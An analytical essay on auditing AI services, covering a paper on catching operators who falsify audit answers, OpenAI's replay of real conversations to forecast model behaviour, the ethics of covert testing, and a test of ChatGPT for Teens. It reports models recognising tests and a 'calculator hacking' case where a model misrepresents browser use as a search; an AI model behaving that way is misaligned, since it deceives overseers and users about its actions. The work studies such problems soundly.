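In this formula, d_C is the gap across the whole pool, N_min is the size of the smaller group in the pool, and n_min is still the size of the smaller group in the audit. γ is a safety margin for chance variation in the audit sample. For the bank, with equal groups and a 95% chance of passing, γ is about 0.21. Subtracting that from a tolerance of 0.10 gives a negative target. The gap can't be negative, so the most the bank can do is remove it entirely. That takes 0.11 × 1,000 = 110 alterations instead of two, and 20 canaries would detect the alterations about 68% of the time instead of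 10%.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The abstract states that an operator "must" falsify many more answers, but the proof shows only that a certain number is sufficient, and a bank willing to gamble could alter far fewer. With ten alterations it could bring the pool's gap down to 0.10 and pass about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so the canaries would again catch it only about 10% of the time. Enlarging the pool therefore improves detection only if the operator makes extra alterations to be confident of passing. Even a bank that altered nothing would pass roughly two times in five, because 400 random applications are too few to distinguish a gap of 0.11 from one of 0.10.

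### The experiments

Godinot and colleagues applied the formulas to three public datasets: credit-card customers, criminal defendants whose risk of reoffending a model predicts (COMPAS), and Twitter posts that a model checks for hate speech (HateDay). They trained a model on each and supposed that its operator wanted to hide half of the gap, with an 80% chance of passing the hidden audit. The pool was twice the size of the audit. These are some of the results with 50 canaries:

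| Dataset and groups compared | Alterations, ordinary audit | Alterations, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

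The chance of detection roughly doubles in most rows, largely because of the set-up. The ordinary audit requires the operator to hide only half of the gap. Under the hidden audit, the number of altered answers in every case matches, within rounding, the number that would remove the whole gap, as with the bank. The proportion of altered answers therefore doubles, and when the probabilities are small, the chance of detection doubles with it. In HateDay, however, one language group makes up only 8% of the pool and the gap is tiny, so even 50 canaries would almost never expose the operator. All these probabilities come from the formula, since no real operator tried to cheat.

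The method has two further limits outside the laboratory. First, it assumes a regulator with the power to impose it, which a university team or a newspaper lacks. Second, the digest in step 2 proves that the operator hasn't changed its answers since storing them, but not that they came from the model its customers use. Only the canaries check that, so the auditor needs to know what customers would be told. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the canaries' answers from crowd workers or from the operator's public API. Crowd workers can judge which answer is correct, but a different answer from the operator may only mean that its model made a mistake. Querying the API is a better check, provided the operator doesn't recognise the auditor, so this open method includes a small concealed test. The operator could at least consent to such spot checks beforehand.

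### Whether the method works for chatbots

The paper covers systems that sort cases into categories and doesn't discuss open-ended chat. According to the paper, the method should extend to other measures if someone can work out how much one altered answer changes the score. A chatbot test can meet that condition if a grader answers a yes-or-no question about each reply, such as whether it contains a working helpline number. If 20 of 400 replies lacked one and the regulator tolerated four, a dishonest operator would have to alter 16 to pass.

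The canaries are a bigger problem, because chatbots don't answer consistently. In the Stanford comparison, two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. At that rate, if the questions are independent, an honest operator would show at least one mismatch on 20 canaries about 66% of the time, as often as the bank that altered 20 answers. An auditor could not treat a single mismatch as proof that answers were altered, and would have to ask each canary many times to learn how often the answers normally vary.

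Conversations are also hard to list in advance. Each message from someone in distress depends on what the chatbot has just written, so a fixed pool can hold only opening messages or scripted exchanges. A table of stored replies would also leave out whatever the product adds around them, such as a warning banner or a change of settings for a teenager's account. The method could replace much of regulators' covert testing on short factual questions, but very little of their testing of how a chatbot treats a child over an evening.

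Another open alternative is to let auditors look inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting the switch, but more queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring a fairness gap. The simulation used small classifiers, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work on a chatbot. Looking inside a model also requires even more cooperation than a pool of questions, and companies resist this access because it could expose trade secrets and private information.

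### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI uses a simulation to address the problem of models recognising tests. The company cuts off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how common each will be after release. OpenAI later grades real traffic in the same way to check the forecast. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The figures of 5.12% for simulated traffic and 5.38% for real traffic suggest that the model has few signs of a test to notice, because the user's side of each conversation is genuine.

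The forecasts were useful, with some large errors. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction 12 times out of 13. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right seven times. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

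OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest rate the method can detect at one case in 200,000 messages, and describes the method as a complement to other testing, including red teaming. A dangerous reply could easily be rarer than that. Each simulation also covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how the conversation would continue.

An outsider faces a more basic difficulty because OpenAI chooses the conversations, runs the model, designs the grading and publishes the results. The simulation can prevent a model from misleading its developer, but it can't reassure a regulator who suspects the developer. Williams and colleagues therefore tried a version for outsiders, using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's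 recent data, and they identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. These results are informative for a free dataset, but an operator can also download WildChat and could recognise its conversations, much as Meta recognised the regulators' searches. Testers would also have to send most longer conversations through an API, because chat windows normally don't let them insert another model's earlier replies. API results can differ from the chatbot's.

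Neither method lets an independent tester check the finished product when it has reason to distrust the operator. A covert test does, so the necessity argument is strongest here. Even in this case, the tester doesn't need total secrecy, because it can give vague notice, as the Stanford team could have done. If a consumer group announced only that it would test a service within the next twelve months, an operator that couldn't pick out the tests would have to behave well all year, which is what the group wants. Announcing tests within a single week would be riskier, because the operator could tighten the whole service for that week. Long, vague notice fails mainly when the operator can recognise the tester's traffic or responds by forbidding the test.

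### Whose consent the replay needs

Replaying real conversations avoids deceiving an operator. But unlike a covert test with an invented user, it can expose people's private lives, because it uses messages they wrote to a chatbot for other purposes. OpenAI can consent to the use of its own model and computers, but not on behalf of the people who wrote those messages.

OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats and business accounts, and automatically removed identifying details beforehand. WildChat's contributors got free access to a chatbot and explicitly agreed that researchers could collect and publish anonymised transcripts. The more general permission that OpenAI's users gave plausibly includes checking the next model for faults, and they have less to fear from an internal replay than from publication. But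 it would be a stretch to read it as permission to give the conversations to outside auditors, even though their involvement would make the results more trustworthy. An operator that wanted to share the conversations should ask users again and say who would read them.

To simulate how coding agents are used inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 sessions from the company's staff. Employees may find it harder than customers to refuse this use of their sessions, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they don't mind.

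Users also write about other people. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to talk to her brother about his drinking can agree to let OpenAI reuse her message, but her brother hasn't agreed and probably doesn't know the conversation exists. Deleting his name makes him harder to identify, but someone who knows the family could still recognise him from the details of a quarrel. The operator can't ask every such person for consent, but it can limit who reads the conversations, have software grade them and publish only totals. Williams and colleagues did the last two.

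## Housing testers and simulated patients: the ethics of testing without consent

Researchers and civil-rights groups were covertly testing landlords, employers and doctors decades before chatbots existed. They had to justify deceiving people who had never agreed to take part, and their arguments are the best starting point for judging covert tests of AI services. Most of these arguments come from work with matched pairs of testers, who look for discrimination in housing and jobs, and simulated patients, who take invented symptoms to clinics and pharmacies.

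### Paired testers

In a paired housing test, two people ask about the same home. Neither wants it. They present themselves as similar in income, work and family, and the organisers try to ensure that they differ only in race. The test needs a pair because a single refusal proves little. A landlord who tells a Black applicant that nothing is available may be telling the truth, but he probably isn't if he offers a white applicant a flat the same day.

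The leading American case grew out of tests near Richmond, Virginia. In March 1978 a fair-housing group, Housing Opportunities Made Equal, sent Sylvia Coleman, who is Black, and Kent Willis, who is white, to ask Havens Realty about its two apartment complexes. On three days, according to their complaint, Havens told Coleman that it had no apartments and told Willis that it had some. Coleman tried again in July, and Havens turned her away but told another white tester that it had apartments. A week later it also turned away Paul Coles, a Black man who did want to rent.

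Havens persuaded the trial court to dismiss the testers' claims for lack of standing, the right to sue, which requires an injury. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously decided that Coleman had been injured, even though she had probably expected a lie. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. Congress had therefore given everyone a right to a truthful answer, including people with no intention of renting. The Act's separate ban on refusing to rent applies only after a "bona fide offer", but Congress left that condition out of the ban on false answers. Willis couldn't sue as a tester because he had been told the truth each time. Coleman couldn't recover as a tester either, because her visits fell outside the Act's 180-day time limit.

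In *Havens*, the justices decided who may sue but did not discuss whether a tester does wrong by posing as a renter, though other American judges have. One court, quoted in *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016), called the deception regrettable but a "relatively small price to pay" for defeating racial discrimination, and added that tests also clear unbiased landlords of false accusations. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard the case of a woman who had sued a hotel over missing disability information on its website, although she had not planned to stay there. The Court declared the case moot and left *Havens* unchanged.

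*Havens* is of limited legal use to someone testing a chatbot, because Coleman relied on a statutory right to a truthful answer, which chatbot users seldom have. The moral point applies better. Havens Realty treated Coleman exactly as it would have treated a Black woman looking for a home, and Coleman's private intentions did not excuse the company.

Researchers later adapted the method to written applications. In a correspondence test, they answer a real job advertisement with two invented applications of equal quality that differ in, for example, the ethnic origin suggested by the name. *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, by Riach and Rich, reports that by the early 2000s such experiments with invented buyers, tenants and applicants had spread to ten countries and had measured rates of employment discrimination against non-white applicants above 25% in Australia,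 Europe and North America.

### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is a trained person who visits or telephones a health service with a scripted complaint and records what the staff do. Researchers ran the first such study in 1973. Pachanov, Könsgen and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated patient methodology applied in health services research*, found 163 reports published between 2004 and 2023, excluding studies confined to pharmacies.

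A German pharmacy study shows how mild the deception can be. In October and November 2020, two master's students each visited all 43 pharmacies in the towns of Schwerin and Neubrandenburg. They asked for a nasal spray and, if staff enquired, said they had had a blocked nose for three days. Langer, Kunow and colleagues (2025), in *Medication Recommendation, Counseling, and Pricing for Nasal Sprays in German Community Pharmacies*, gave a point for each of eight things staff should have asked or explained. The median score over the 86 visits was 2. No staff member mentioned the five-day limit in the pharmacists' own guideline, although prolonged use can itself cause nasal inflammation. The students did not score friendliness, because that would have been a matter of taste. They ended each visit by pretending to have forgotten their wallet, so that no medicine went to waste.

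In March 2020 the team wrote to all the pharmacies to explain the study and tell them that visits would take place that year. The letter gave no dates or scenario, and the pharmacies could not opt out. Langer and colleagues write that they sent it partly "to ensure informed consent", but people who cannot refuse have not consented. The letter did give the pharmacies advance notice, which is worth having for other reasons. After the visits, each pharmacy received its own results alongside anonymous results for the others.

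Researchers can also test clinics with pairs of simulated patients. In Bisgaier and Rhodes's *Auditing Access to Specialty Care for Children with Public Insurance* (2011), callers telephoned 273 specialist clinics in Cook County, Illinois, twice each to request an appointment for a child, who had public insurance in one call and private insurance in the other. The clinics refused 66% of the publicly insured children and 11% of the privately insured. At the 89 clinics that accepted both, the publicly insured children would have waited 22 days longer on average.

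In 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a similar study. According to HealthExec's *HHS*, callers would have contacted 465 primary-care doctors in nine states, once with each kind of insurance. Doctors protested that the government was spying on them, and the department shelved the study within days of the first newspaper report. Karin Rhodes, who had co-written the Illinois study, told TIME that people object more to such audits when a government runs them. According to a briefing by NHeLP (2024), a health-law advocacy group, a federal rule of May 2024 will nonetheless require annual independent secret-shopper surveys of Medicaid managed care, with published results, from the first contract period after July 2028.

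Rhodes and Franklin Miller, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, used the abandoned study to analyze the ethics of the method (Rhodes and Miller, 2012). They concluded that researchers may study health workers without their consent if the intrusion is slight, the data stay confidential, the risks and burdens are minimal and society could learn something valuable. They added that the need for consent grows as researchers interact more with their subjects. Rhodes had a stake in the conclusion because she used the method herself, but the conditions are strict enough to exclude many studies.

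### The argument and its premises

The defences offered in both traditions fit together into one argument, with five premises:

1. The people tested offer a service to the public, and the test concerns how they provide it.
2. No less deceptive method would yield the information.
3. The risk and burden to those tested are minimal.
4. The results do not expose individuals.
5. The results serve the public.

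If all of these are true, the argument goes, testers may proceed without consent.

The fact that a service is public mainly answers objections about privacy. Frank Bovenkerk, who wrote a 1992 manual on discrimination tests, argued that hiring is not entirely private because the law already regulates it. Even in a doctor's consulting room, Blinkhorn (2013) points out in *Secret Shoppers and Conflicts of Interest*, the privacy belongs to the patient, who may tell anyone what the doctor did. Mark Hall, a professor of law and public health, told Relias Media for *"Mystery patient" research* that phoning for an appointment or a price does not affect the special trust between doctor and patient, but that sending a false patient to be examined could damage it and needs extra justification.

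People who offer a service to the public can still object to being lied to, so a tester's lie is excusable only if the test requires it. Landlords who discriminate are unlikely to do it in front of an inspector. Asking for individual consent can also spoil a study because professionals talk to each other. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, a study in Mumbai and Patna, reports that two ethics committees waived doctors' consent partly because the doctors were meeting at association events during the study and might have worked out who the simulated patients were.

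The premise about exposure matters a great deal in academic work, but it is less secure than it looks. Rolf Nygren, the law professor who assessed two Swedish teams' proposals for correspondence tests, recommended rejecting them because they put employers' reputations and finances at risk. Researchers usually answer this worry by publishing only totals. The sociologist Devah Pager wanted employers' identities guarded so closely that nobody could link a firm to a study of discrimination. But Housing Opportunities Made Equal took Havens to court by name, and few people would say that it should have published an anonymous average instead. Researchers can measure how common discrimination is without naming anyone, but a group trying to stop a particular landlord has to name that landlord, who then gets to see the evidence and answer it.

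Tests of AI services are more like the Havens case than the pharmacy study. An anonymous average across five chatbots is nearly useless to a parent choosing between them, so testers name the products. Mistakes then do more damage, because a wrong score attaches to one company. A tester who names an operator therefore has a greater duty to be accurate than Langer and colleagues had toward any single pharmacy. However, testers rarely have a good reason to name the operator's employees.

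Whether the results serve the public depends partly on who collects them. In Blinkhorn's essay, an invented insurer, Delta Health, writes to its clinics that its employees will pose as patients. Blinkhorn defends secret shoppers in general but opposes this plan. Delta promises to share each clinic's results only with that clinic, so she wonders why it would pay for the test and suspects that it wants grounds for dropping expensive doctors. She would accept a test by an outside firm if the clinic helped choose what to measure, no one was dismissed because of the results, and Delta didn't receive them. Her suspicion applies to any tester with a stake in the outcome, but a stake doesn't make the findings false. If Delta's shoppers had discovered that a clinic never answered its telephone, patients would have been better off knowing.

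### Using people

The most serious objection is that testers use the people they deceive. A pharmacist who spends ten minutes advising a student with a feigned nasal complaint believes she is helping someone, but she is supplying data and might have refused if asked. Under respect for persons, one of the basic principles of American research ethics, she should have had the choice.

Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, reply that labour and housing markets are already full of untruths, that discrimination does great social harm, and that no other technique is as accurate. The first argument is weak. Some landlords lie to tenants, but that doesn't justify lying to honest landlords, and a paired test deceives both kinds. Blinkhorn's version, that patients lie to doctors anyway, has the same fault. Most patients who understate their drinking would still object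 to sending doctors simulated patients.

A better reply is that testers ask people only to do their ordinary work. Bovenkerk observed that they don't lure employers into anything unusual. The employer reads an application and decides as he normally would. The pharmacist gives advice that she has a professional duty to give anyone who asks. Michelle Meyer, a bioethics scholar quoted by Relias Media, makes the related point that medical volunteers give up something for other people's benefit, such as an extra vial of blood, while doctors are already trained and paid to serve patients. Testing whether they do so requires no sacrifice beyond the job. This makes the wrong much smaller but doesn't remove it, because the pharmacist still acted on a false belief that someone gave her on purpose.

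Riach and Rich object to deceiving the testers themselves. Some experimenters don't tell testers the purpose of a study, in case testers who know they are looking for racism behave in ways that provoke it. Riach and Rich think this is unjustified, because it may harm the testers and researchers can control for such effects in other ways. An organisation that hires contractors to play distressed users on a chatbot should likewise tell them what they are taking part in. Caring for testers can also involve training, as in the Indian study, where simulated patients were taught how to avoid injections.

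### Wasted time and lost trust

Every false applicant takes up time that a real one could have used. As Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Newt Gingrich opposed funding for employment testers, arguing that they made innocent businesses waste resources on interviews. Researchers have responded mostly by keeping the burden small. Correspondence testers usually approach each firm once, with two or three applications, and decline interviews quickly. *Secret shopper studies*, a guide to telephone audits of health care, recommends keeping scripts short and making no real bookings. Meyer would limit the method to non-emergency care.

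If each visit lasted five minutes, Langer and colleagues took ten minutes from each pharmacy. That is hardly a serious loss in return for learning that nobody was giving the recommended warning. But ethics committees assess studies one at a time, so when many people want to test the same service, no committee adds up the burden of all those individually trivial tests. The most popular chatbots are in this position. Their operators can usually cover the computing costs, but their human reviewers are in much shorter supply.

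Trust is harder to protect by limiting the number of tests. If doctors know that some patients are fake, they may begin to doubt the real ones. Meyer suggests that they could instead see the visits as part of improving a system they depend on. That seems reasonable for appointment calls, where a receptionist who suspects a test can still book the appointment. It is less convincing where suspicion changes the decision. A reviewer at an AI company who has handled several invented suicidal teenagers may take a little longer over the next case, and if that case is real, the delay could harm the child. How often this happens is unknown, but a tester who feigns a crisis can't dismiss the risk as easily as one who asks about nasal sprays.

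### Defending the practice in public

The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed a general test for lies in *Lying* (1978). The liar should first look for a truthful alternative, then weigh the moral reasons on each side, and finally ask whether the lie could be justified to a public of reasonable people. Liars judge their own motives generously, so Bok thought imagining this public was not enough and wanted the perspective of the deceived represented. She also wanted deceptive practices by governments to be openly debated beforehand. Drivers can know that unmarked police cars exist, for example, and can vote against them, without knowing which cars they are.

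Paired housing tests do well by this standard. An honest landlord can accept that testers will sometimes call on him, because he has nothing to hide and the tests make it harder for his competitors to get away with discrimination. Only a landlord who wants to discriminate has a strong reason to object, and he can't state it in public. Delta's plan does badly, because its clinics would have accepted a test of quality but not one meant to find doctors to drop. By the same standard, an AI company could reasonably tell its customers that nobody should flood its crisis team with false emergencies, but it could hardly tell them that nobody should ever check, without warning, how its chatbot treats children.

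General advance notice replaces this imaginary audience with a real one. *Do Secret Shoppers Have a Place in Medicine?* (Frederick, 2008) discusses a case in which a clinic director tells the staff that mystery shoppers will soon start calling. The staff don't know which callers are fake, but they know about the practice and can object to it. Of the 163 reports that Pachanov and colleagues reviewed, 79 stated that health workers had known beforehand that covert assessments would take place, 14 stated that they hadn't, and 70 didn't address the question. A researcher who claims that any warning would ruin a study has to explain why it didn't ruin those 79.

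Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposed "second-order consent", in which people are told before they enrol that a study will involve deception, and agree to it without learning what the deception is. An AI operator could easily give this kind of consent by publishing a statement that it accepts unannounced tests within stated limits. Testers would then have permission, and the results would still come from covert tests because the operator would not know which accounts were false.

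### When research rules waive consent

American research rules allow an institutional review board to waive consent on conditions close to the premises above. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires that the study involve no more than minimal risk, that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, that they use identifiable private information only if they could not practicably do without it, and that the waiver not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. Whenever appropriate, subjects must also receive further relevant information afterwards. "Not practicably" has to mean more than "not conveniently", or any researcher who found consent forms tedious could meet that condition. Pager argued that discrimination audits can meet an earlier version of these conditions.

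The final condition is debriefing, which researchers often skip. Only 12 of the 163 simulated-patient reports said that the health workers received feedback, and 148 didn't mention feedback. Some researchers omit debriefing on purpose. According to Zschirnt, a German team that sent out false job applications decided not to tell the employers because doing so wouldn't improve the chances of minority applicants, might make the method too well known, and could get the employees who had made the decisions into trouble. Pager had raised the same worry about employees.

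For AI services, the case against debriefing is much weaker. An operator that learns of a failure can often correct it for every user, so telling the operator may do more good than publishing the study. The testing method is also already known, so debriefing would not expose it. Debriefing could still harm employees, because a company might blame a reviewer who missed an invented emergency. Testers could adopt Blinkhorn's condition that nobody loses a job over the results.

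Telling people afterwards that they were deceived can also be difficult. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* describes volunteers in online experiments who close the browser window before the researchers can explain the deception. A chatbot tester doesn't know whether anyone at the company read the conversation, or who did, and only the operator can find out. A tester who has feigned a crisis should therefore promptly give the operator the account names and conversation times, so that it can tell any reviewer that nobody was in danger.

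Review boards may never consider the reviewer. US rules define a human subject, roughly, as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information. A researcher who tests a chatbot gathers information about software, so Figueira and colleagues had good grounds for concluding that they needed no approval. But the same reasoning would exempt a test that sent false emergencies to a crisis team, because the researcher would be learning nothing about the team. The definition doesn't cover people whom research disturbs but doesn't study. Two studies, one of Linux's maintainers and one of websites' privacy practices, later made this gap obvious.

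### Who is deceived when software answers

When Havens's agent spoke to Coleman, the agent formed a false belief about her. But when a tester gives a chatbot a false age, a person may never read it unless something triggers a review. If no one reads it, it is hard to say whom the tester has wronged.

The company could be misled in a weaker sense, because a tester posing as a teenager adds one to a user count that an executive might read. This is trivial for a few dozen accounts among hundreds of millions. It would matter more at a small service if a third of new users were testers claiming to be 12 and managers decided to hire a child-safety specialist as a result.

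Employees, however, can be deceived as fully as any pharmacist, which changes how Rhodes and Miller's rule about interaction applies. In a clinic, a longer visit takes more of somebody's time, so its length is a fair measure of the burden. With a chatbot, a tester could exchange a thousand messages about gardening without involving anyone, while one message describing an overdose could occupy a reviewer within the hour. The burden therefore depends on the amount of contact with people, which the tester can only estimate. Hall's distinction between the front desk and the examination room applies in the same way. A question about opening hours stays at the front desk however long the chat lasts, but a feigned crisis may go further.

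Correspondence testers have long faced a smaller version of the problem with terms of service. Their invented applicants need email addresses, and Zschirnt notes that Yahoo required users to give true information and Microsoft forbade false details at sign-up. Researchers opened the accounts anyway, and in 2016 Zschirnt knew of no case in which they had faced legal consequences. One team in California avoided the problem by setting up its own email service. The email companies in those studies were bystanders with little reason to care. An AI operator has more reason to enforce its terms because its own service is being tested, and testers cannot avoid those terms by setting up a service of their own.

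### Companies and consent

The rule that research needs consent developed in response to medical abuse, especially the experiments Nazi doctors performed on prisoners. It protects people's control over their bodies, their private lives and their time. A company has no body or private life, and it can't feel humiliation. When we say a test harmed a company, we mean that it harmed the people who own it, work for it or rely on it, or that it used the company's property in a way the company had forbidden.

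A company therefore has a weaker claim than a person to refuse a test. Requiring companies' consent would let the firms that most need scrutiny refuse it. Havens, for example, would never have agreed to Coleman's visits. A person who declines to join a medical study withholds something of her own, but a company that refuses to have its public service examined also withholds information from its customers, who may have a better claim to it.

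The company's claim still matters, because it pays for the computing and can have good reasons for its rules. A ban on automated queries, for example, may protect other users from a slow service, and a ban on false ages may help keep adults out of spaces meant for teenagers. A tester who breaks such a rule has to show that the test doesn't cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A tester who gives a false age, but reads only their own conversations and uses an account that can't contact other users, would respect the purpose of the age rule while breaking its wording.

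Companies can also consent on behalf of their employees, to some extent. *Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales* (Collins, Moles and colleagues, 2020) lists an institution's agreement for its staff as a possible source of consent, alongside agreement from individuals or a professional body. This is sensible for ordinary work. A bank can agree that its reviewers will sometimes handle test alerts, as it can agree to fire drills. A company has less justification for agreeing that its reviewers will read, without warning, an invented child's account of wanting to die. The company could ask reviewers whether they consent to such tests when they take the job, which would be a form of Wendler's second-order consent.

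For the smallest operators, there is almost no difference between the company and a person. Suppose a sleep therapist runs an advice chatbot alone and reads every flagged conversation herself. A tester who pretends to the chatbot to be in despair deceives her personally. She has as strong a claim to object as any doctor visited by a simulated patient, even though her business is registered as a company.

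### Honesty towards models

A covert test may also deceive the model. Anthropic takes this concern seriously in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. The company says it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other needs, including tests in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to stage for real. It also hopes to find ways for Claude to trust what the company tells it when it matters.

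Anthropic wrote this about its own conduct, and outside testers have made no such commitment. If models have no interests, typing a false age into a chatbot does not wrong the model. If they do, a harmless false claim probably wrongs them only slightly, and the comparison with the pharmacist suggests that good reasons could outweigh that wrong. A long and cruel scenario would be harder to excuse, and a tester who is unsure can often get the same information from a shorter one.

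A more practical reason for restraint doesn't depend on what models are. Developers can train new models on text that includes accounts of earlier tests, and a model that has learned from them that testers pose as teenagers may treat a real teenager as a tester. Doctors raised the same worry about simulated patients, but a doctor can examine the patient, while a chatbot usually has only the user's messages.

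## Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

In the summer of 2026, testers working for Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, posed as teenagers on ChatGPT. They gave false ages and acted out suicidal crises, so most of the arguments about housing testers and simulated patients apply to them. Partway through the testing, OpenAI relaunched ChatGPT's protections for teenagers, so the testers could compare the product before and after the relaunch.

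### What OpenAI promised

On 18 August OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode for users aged 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised that the company would automatically place users in this mode if they gave an age in that range or if its software estimated that they were under 18. Extra safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content would apply by default. Parents who linked their account to their child's would get notifications in "limited high-risk situations", and OpenAI was adding notifications about eating disorders. ChatGPT would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. For homework, Study Mode would take pupils through a problem step by step, and parents could set Study Hours, during which it would be on by default.

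Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying parents would take OpenAI's claims to mean that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like a friend and won't simply do the homework. OpenAI's wording was narrower, offering alerts in limited situations and Study Hours as a default setting. Some of the later dispute was about whether to hold the company to its wording or to what a parent would understand by it.

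### Why the testers needed a false age

The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, published the results on 7 October in a risk assessment titled *ChatGPT for Teens*. It explains that the teen product is a collection of settings, hidden prompts and classifiers rather than a separate app. ChatGPT turns these on for accounts known or suspected to belong to teenagers. An adult who signs up with her real birthdate gets the ordinary ChatGPT, so she can't use it to test whether a 13-year-old's parent would receive an alert.

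The lie was a modest one. ChatGPT asked for an age at sign-up and never asked the testers to prove it. Claiming to be 13 also gained them nothing, because it led to a more restricted service, and they did not test group chats, where they might have met real teenagers. (Meta's testers have given false ages to rival companies' chatbots, but with a commercial interest in the result.)

Real teenagers could have tested the homework features with their parents' permission, but nobody should ask a 13-year-old to spend an hour pretending to be suicidal. OpenAI could also have supplied teen accounts, and the Institute has asked it to give independent researchers access before and after each release. But OpenAI would then have known which accounts to watch. The case for giving a false age is therefore strong for the crisis tests and weaker for the homework tests.

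### The design and the scoring

The Institute ran the first round from 13 July to 17 August on paid accounts registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and to 17-year-olds without a linked parent. The second round, from 25 August to 28 September, added free accounts and other ages. Each round used about half of the more than 4,000 prompts, mostly with ChatGPT's default settings.

The mental-health tests used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, so the testers could not adjust the standard to fit the replies. The testers then recorded whether each reply named a crisis hotline, referred the user to a specific type of professional, pointed to a general medical resource or encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult. Clinicians separately judged the quality of the replies. The Institute did not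 measure how often its scorers agreed with each other, a weakness that is more serious for judging whether a reply sounds too much like a friend than for checking whether it contains a hotline.

These are the results for the 201 prompts, on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
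| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The Institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74% in the fourth row. The figure was only three points higher before launch, a difference of about six replies on 201 prompts. Chatbots often answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so this difference could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in hotlines is harder to explain as chance.

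The cause of that fall is also unclear. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the Institute acknowledges that its design can't separate the effect of such a change from that of the teen settings. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have helped, since an equal fall in hotline mentions on those accounts would have meant that the teen settings were probably not responsible.

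### The missing alerts

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the testers opened more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each one to a parent account before chatting. They divided the accounts among four personas: a suicidal 14-year-old, a 13-year-old who harmed herself, and two older girls with eating disorders. The conversations ran for set times, from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, but no alert arrived for any of the accounts.

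The ordinary mental-health tests produced four alerts. Before launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one account registered to a 13-year-old, and the parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After launch, a different account sent 450 prompts and set off two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and they were not repeated when the conversations continued. The Institute reports that when it tested mental-health apps made for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

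The Institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. But when it sent OpenAI a draft, the company said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of history and had presumably been linked for weeks too, so both explanations fit them equally well.

Only results from new accounts linked for more than three hours can distinguish between the two. The Institute found that some of the new accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not, but it doesn't say how many were in each group. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that "several" were past the activation period and still produced nothing.

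The number matters because of how much a run of silent accounts can prove. Suppose alerts fail in a proportion *f* of conversations like these. If the accounts behave independently, the chance that all *n* of them stay silent is *f*^*n*. The smallest value of *f* that gives this at least a 5% chance is

0.05^(1/*n*).

With 13 valid accounts, the failure rate would have to be at least 79%. With five, it would be at least 55%, and with three, at least 37%. Even a 37% failure rate would be a serious problem for a parent relying on the alerts, but three valid accounts would support a much weaker claim than "more than a dozen" suggests.

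The testers could have repeated the experiment with fairly little effort by linking new accounts, waiting a day and running it again. If they used one account for each persona and length of conversation, the whole set took a little over eight hours of chatting. Another careful round would have meant more invented emergencies, which might take up a human reviewer's time, but the result was important enough to justify it. Instead, the Institute added an editorial note and stood by its interpretation.

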